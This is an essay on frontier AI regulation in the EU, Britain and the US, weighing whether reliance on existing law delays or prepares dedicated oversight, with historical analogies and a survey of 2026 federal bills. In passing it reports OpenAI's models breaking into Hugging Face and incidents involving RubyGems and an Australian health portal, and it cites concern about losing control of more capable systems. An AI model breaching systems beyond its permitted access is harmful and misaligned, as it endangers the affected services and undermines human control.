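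Product law starts from a product's intended purpose, and the Commission's original 2021 draft used that purpose to decide whether an AI system was high-risk. A large language model has no single purpose. If legislators held its developer responsible as the manufacturer for every possible use, the developer would have to assess the model for hiring, medicine, policing and much else. If they instead put all the duties on the small company that built a hiring tool with the model, that company would have to vouch for something it couldn't inspect. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes general-purpose AI as more of a service, which "does not fit the product mold".

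ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 made the problem urgent, and negotiators added a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it and have a policy for respecting copyright. Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, a term more familiar from banking regulation. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission can also update the threshold without new legislation, which makes the European test much easier to keep current.

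Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The chapter's duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, examine a model directly and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

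Product law shapes even this chapter, because its duties apply to models that a provider places on the European market. A model that a developer uses only for internal research may therefore fall outside it, even though California would require a report on the same model.

The definition of a serious incident causes similar trouble because it was written for AI systems, the finished products, and not for the models inside them. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May 2026. The company also has not disclosed whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may partly explain this and recommends reading the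 definition according to its purpose. That would help, though a company facing fines will prefer the narrower reading until a court or the Commission rejects it.

Many scholars describe the European approach as driven by fundamental rights, but Mei and Sag (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* that it is mainly a way of managing risk and keeping institutions stable, and that other democracies should not assume they must copy it. The AI Act supports their claim about risk, since its standards, self-certification and product recalls all come from safety law. But rights still affect its content. Hiring and credit count as high-risk largely because bad decisions there can violate people's rights, and a faulty hiring tool rarely causes physical injury.

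### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

In 2023 the British government asked existing regulators to oversee AI instead of writing a general AI law. Regulators of data protection, finance, competition, medicines and other fields were to apply five common principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, using the powers they already had. Who the law covers, who enforces it and what the penalties are therefore depend on the sector.

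This can work quickly when a regulator already has a suitable rule. In October 2023 the data-protection regulator provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks of My AI, a chatbot it offered to teenagers. Snap produced a better assessment, and the regulator closed the case the following May. Existing law was enough to make Snap examine the chatbot's risks, at least those to privacy.

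Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers cannot be expected to do it alone. She writes about the American debate, but her case is general. A hospital knows which of its staff rely on a model and what happens when it fails, but the model's developer usually doesn't. The argument is persuasive for uses of AI, but it leaves open who should oversee a model that no sector has started to use.

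Britain's AI Security Institute partly fills that gap. It tests frontier models, but ministers set it up without the legal power to demand a model or block its release, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Ministers delayed the promised bill during 2025, and in mid-August 2026 Prabhakar and colleagues still described Britain as relying on existing sectoral regulators.

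### Rearranged parts and a new trigger

The new AI statutes mostly rearrange older law. Legislators took parts from privacy, securities and labour law, bank supervision and product safety, and added the new statutes to the laws already in force. The California, New York and Illinois statutes all specify that their duties do not replace existing ones.

Unlike the older laws, the American statutes apply once a developer trains a large enough model, even without a sale, export or injured person. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) recommended going further and regulating large AI developers as companies, as American law does with banks and insurers, because rules about particular models or uses can miss the most distinctive risks. The states partly did this by adding a revenue test and requiring frameworks that cover a company's internal conduct, but they kept a threshold based on the model.

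Borrowing can also make a new law stronger. Manufacturers have long had to recall unsafe goods, so European legislators had a remedy ready for unsafe AI models, and the Commission can now take such a model off the market. The three American state statutes cover catastrophes that could kill more than 50 people, but they give officials only the power to collect reports and seek fines. None of the three would let the state stop a release that the developer's framework allowed, even if the developer's own published assessment showed that the model was likely to cause such a catastrophe.

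## Whether reliance on old law delays or prepares dedicated oversight

*Dedicated oversight* means a statute and an enforcement body created specifically for the risks of frontier models. The state frontier acts are a partial version, but Congress has passed nothing comparable. Some critics blame reliance on existing laws for this, because officials who can already act on AI have less need to ask for new powers. Others expect that reliance to lead to a dedicated statute, because officials learn from using existing laws and everyone sees how badly they fit.

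### How old law could delay a new one

One argument that reliance on old law delays dedicated oversight is that legislators feel less pressure to write a new statute when an agency can respond to a problem under an existing one. For example, Commerce took Fable 5 off the market in an evening without a vote in Congress.

Investment in existing law creates path dependence. The people who know the field best have built their careers on the old statutes, so they have a reason to resist a new one.

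Divided committee jurisdiction can also delay dedicated oversight. In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee handles export control, Financial Services handles the Defense Production Act, and Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection. A frontier AI statute could involve all three, and each chair can slow it down. Agencies also tend to resist bills that would move their powers elsewhere. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) proposes a joint committee of both chambers, which could write a bill without first settling which existing committee has jurisdiction over AI.

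Even if all of this is true, a statute becomes harder to pass with each year that regulators rely on old law only if the obstacles grow faster than the demand for a new law, and public failures of old law can increase that demand. Companies' existing investments can also make a statute easier to pass. Most large frontier developers had already published safety frameworks when California made them compulsory, so the law required little that was new to them.

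### A toy model

A series of sensible decisions can produce a poor result, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose officials face ten AI cases in a row and choose a legal regime for each. Extending old law yields a benefit of 4, plus 1 for each earlier case in which they extended it. Using a new regime yields a benefit of 2, plus 3 for each earlier case in which they used it.

In the first case, extending old law has a payoff of 4 and using the new regime has a payoff of 2, so the officials extend old law. In the second case, the payoff from old law rises to 5, while the payoff from the new regime stays at 2 because nobody has used it. The gap widens with each case, so officials who decide one case at a time never switch. Over ten cases, their payoffs rise from 4 to 13 and total 85. If they had used the new regime from the start, their payoffs would have risen from 2 to 29 and totaled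 155.

Switching to the new regime becomes less useful the later it happens. After three extensions of old law, switching for the remaining seven cases would yield 77, while continuing with old law would yield 70. After four, switching would yield 57 and continuing would yield 63, so even officials who planned ahead would stay with old law.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the new regime improves three times as fast as old law. If it gained only 1 per use, it would total 65 over ten cases, and extending old law would be the right choice throughout. The second is that experience with old law does not improve the new regime. If each extension also added 2 to the new regime's yield, the two regimes would tie in the third case, and in the fourth the new one would yield 8 and old law 7. Officials would then switch without any foresight and finish with a total of 134.

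The two camps disagree largely about how much of that experience carries over. The model also leaves out an important obstacle. In the model, the same people can choose either regime, but an agency can extend a statute by itself, while only Congress can replace one.

### The preparation argument after June 2026

Officials who enforce an old law against AI companies learn which records to ask for and which harms the law doesn't cover. They may also hire people who understand the technology. On 25 June 2026, thirteen days after the export letter, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The centre already tested frontier models, so legislators were at least building on a body that officials already used.

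The letter is weaker evidence of expertise inside Commerce. Saif Khan, who advised the department under President Biden, said officials had earlier dismissed the risks, and so had done "no preparatory work" and hired no experts. He called the result "opaque, almost vibes-based". The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) relays his remarks from Politico.

Agency expertise does not automatically reach the people who write statutes. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants to rebuild the technical advisory office that Congress closed in 1995.

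The second part of the preparation argument is that misuse of old law creates demand for real rules. The Next Web reports that executives at frontier companies considered June's improvised controls more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, and one complained of de facto licensing. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, said there was "a real need for a formal process". Even *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a post by opponents of licensing in the newsletter Out of Control, concluded that Congress must act and asked for clear standards and transparent procedures.

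The timing weakens this evidence. On 2 June OpenAI called for a mandatory evaluation system, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026). On 10 June Amodei wrote that frontier models should go through technical testing under rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Both statements came before the letter of 12 June, so the letter can't have caused them.

The companies that spoke up afterwards mostly wanted predictability, and Lekas said either an executive order or legislation could provide it. According to The Next Web, some were also afraid that the White House would retaliate if they pressed it. Once Fable 5 was back on sale and OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6, they had less reason to lobby for a statute. In November, Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, did ask the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition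 calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). By then Democrats had won the elections, which may explain the request better than the events of June.

### Privacy, drugs and securities

American privacy law is the best historical example for the argument that relying on old law delays dedicated oversight. The FTC brought its first internet privacy case in 1998, against the web-hosting service GeoCities, using its existing authority over deceptive practices. Two years later, a majority of commissioners asked Congress for a general online privacy law. In 2001 a new chairman dropped the request and promised more enforcement of existing laws instead. The FTC has since brought many privacy cases, but Congress has still not passed such a law.

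In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Congress held hearings, and in 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty, which was possible because Facebook had already been under an FTC order. The scandal didn't lead to a federal privacy law. A House committee approved a general privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but it never reached the floor, partly because Californians objected that it would override their state's law.

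That dispute would probably have blocked the bill even if the FTC had never brought a privacy case, so it's hard to blame Section 5 for all of the delay. The FTC's experience also helped Congress legislate once. In June 1998 the agency reported that most children's websites collected personal information, usually without involving parents, and Congress passed a children's privacy law that October.

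The history of drug regulation supports both sides. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines but didn't require testing before sale. By 1933 the Food and Drug Administration wanted a replacement and put together an exhibition of harmful products that the law allowed. The replacement bill stalled for five years, partly because the Federal Trade Commission and its allies in Congress wanted the commission to keep control of drug advertising.

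In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine made with diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested poison was not itself illegal. Officials could seize the medicine because its label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, but it contained none. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. That year it also banned unfair or deceptive practices, in a law that gave the FTC power over drug advertising.

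The FDA was better prepared for the next crisis. In the early 1960s thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by using the 1938 law to demand more evidence. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, though it was mainly about prices. The thalidomide disaster won the bill enough votes to pass, and in 1962 legislators dropped most of the price provisions and required proof that drugs work. In 1938, by contrast, the earlier disaster had supplied both the idea of testing before sale and the votes for it.

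Securities law changed fastest. Before 1929 investors relied mostly on state laws, beginning with one in Kansas in 1911, and sellers could often avoid them by mailing offers from another state. Share prices then fell by almost 90% between 1929 and 1932, and voters elected a new president and Congress. In May 1933 Congress required companies to register new securities and disclose their finances. It gave the job to the FTC, an existing agency, and moved it to the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a year later. Nearly every state had a securities law by then, but those laws did not noticeably slow Congress.

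Three cases are too few to separate the effect of old law from everything else that differed between them. In the two fields where Congress acted, it took a disaster that legislators could not ignore, and on drugs a bill was already waiting. The Facebook scandal killed nobody, and the parties had not agreed on a bill. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and passed the Dodd-Frank banking reforms only after unemployment had peaked at 10%. They argue that waiting for a disaster may be fatal with AI, because people might not recover from losing control of a system more capable than themselves. If so, even a short delay caused by old law would matter a great deal.

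### Regulatory debt

Programmers take on *technical debt* when they accept messy code to meet a deadline. This can be worthwhile, but each new feature then takes more work to add, until the team has to stop and rebuild. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) apply the idea to law. They argue that the government takes on regulatory debt when it relies on "laws written for separate purposes, other industries, and a different political economy".

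They trace the debt back well before the June letter. Developers train models on data from websites, social media and data brokers, run them in the cloud, and reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. Congress never properly regulated those markets, so they think a law covering only a few frontier developers would leave most of the problem unaddressed. They want Congress to rebuild technology regulation and create an expert agency responsible for safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

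Privacy is an example of how delaying legislation can make a problem harder to fix. In 2000, a general privacy statute could have limited the personal data companies collected. Developers have since trained models on much of that data, which is very hard to undo.

The metaphor is misleading, however, because a software team that takes a shortcut can later rewrite its own code, while the FTC can't rewrite the FTC Act. If the agency had refused to pursue Rite Aid because the statute was old, shoppers would have had less protection and Congress might still not have acted. The essay's criticism therefore applies better to Congress than to the officials who extend old laws.

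Some extensions of existing law leave little for later legislation to fix. The ban on job discrimination, for example, covers an employer's software as readily as it covers a written test. A new statute can also become outdated quickly, as the European Commission found when language models did not fit its 2021 draft of the AI Act.

The proposed agency's breadth is a practical problem. Legislators could not agree on privacy alone, and Ramzanali and Lenhart would add competition and AI safety. They accept that narrower rules for frontier companies "may be necessary today", but warn that Congress might pass the narrow law and then lose interest in the rest.

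### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in the summer of 2026 that the industry set up a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

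A private body can attract experts by paying salaries closer to the industry's, and it can change its rules faster, without following the full procedure that binds agencies. But FINRA works because of the law around it. It enforces securities statutes that Congress passed, the SEC supervises it and approves its rules, and most brokers who deal with the public have to join. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that federal courts have tied its legitimacy to the SEC's supervision.

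Congress created the SEC in 1934 and authorised self-regulatory associations of brokers in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor opened in 1939. An AI equivalent of FINRA created before an AI regulator would have no agency above it and no statute to enforce, and a developer that disliked a ruling could leave. Rival companies that agreed to delay their releases might also need protection from antitrust suits. Better Markets, a financial-reform group that Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more generally to letting the AI industry regulate itself while a few companies race for market share.

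### The federal bills

In June 2026 Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee those audits and gain the power to make rules. In return, the draft would override state laws on how companies develop models. The override would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how companies use AI. The ACLU replied that this would leave them little power, because discriminatory behaviour may already be built into a model during development.

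On 23 July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill taken from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It covers risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). It would also set uniform national standards so that companies don't face differing state rules. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for the bill to include language on containing models and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

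That break-in also prompted the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down and would let federal officials step in when a system causes harm. In September the Senate blocked a similar Republican bill (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The summer's events led to more bills but no law, which is roughly what either the delay or the preparation argument would lead us to expect at this stage.

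Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Its sponsors can introduce it again, but committees will have to start over.

### Registration, review and a speed limit

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a smaller first step. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with a national office before deploying them, and tell it in confidence about their training data, tests and known risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so officials could stop a model's sale by suspending its registration. New York's new office will register developers, but not individual models.

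Hadfield hopes the registry would become the "seed crystal" of whatever agency the evidence later justifies. This would put the preparation argument into practice, with the advantage that staff would learn about frontier models directly instead of through cases about shoplifting alerts or exports. However, a registry limited to deployed models would miss models that developers keep for themselves.

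*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) goes further and proposes an agency to review the security of frontier models, with emergency powers written for the purpose. Opponents expect the industry or the White House to capture such an agency. Rasser answers that in June the government acted on one company's private claims about another company's product, which is already a form of capture. That is a good argument for having a procedure, though a badly designed agency could stay captured longer than an official who writes a single letter.

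The most demanding proposal is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this as a legal speed limit and says Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. Unlike most of the existing laws extended to AI, such a rule would apply to a model that its developer uses only internally.

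*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Before it appeared, David Sacks had already accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Out of Control). Critics have reason to look closely at a pacing rule written by a company that is ahead, since it could keep rivals behind, but the leading developer would also be the first to have to wait. The plan's merits depend more on whether officials could tell when a model is strong enough to trigger the wait.

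The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in OpenAI's June proposals, which list duties that have to be carried out in sequence but don't state the prerequisites for the later ones. A government can't enforce severe-risk evaluations, for example, until somebody knows how to run them reliably.

| Proposal | What it would need first | Status in early December 2026 |
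|---|---|---|
| New expert agency | A broad statute and specialist staff | Proposed; Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed campaigned for an independent AI agency |
| Self-regulatory body like FINRA | A statute to enforce and an agency to supervise it | Proposed, with support from several chief executives |
| FRONTIER Act | Passage by 3 January 2027, or a new introduction | Introduced in the House in July; not law |
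| Registration of models | A short statute and a small expert office | Proposed; no federal registry exists |
| Amodei's plan | A statute and evaluators who can judge training runs | Published in November; little support outside Anthropic |

### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. By the middle of the month they had 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few undecided, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on companies' liability for harm.

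Trump said before the vote that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate, or slightly fewer if they win the undecided seats. Even sending him an ordinary bill would usually take five Republican senators, because ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes.

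Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, still thinks legislation is more likely than people expect. He told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to favour light regulation because a heavier bill would not survive it.

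In the most plausible bargain, the one in the June draft, Democrats get audits and incident reports and Republicans get limits on state laws. It became harder to strike as more states passed frontier AI laws, because those states' legislators now have laws they could lose. The general privacy bill also failed partly over limits on state laws.

Democrats don't need the president's signature to hold hearings, and WilmerHale expects them to question Commerce about its export decisions and the Pentagon about its dealings with frontier developers. Hearings helped prepare the securities laws of the 1930s and Kefauver's drug bill. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) also proposes a bipartisan commission like the one that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. If neither hearings nor a commission leads to a statute that the president will sign, federal officials will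 probably keep using the old laws until at least January 2029, when his term ends.
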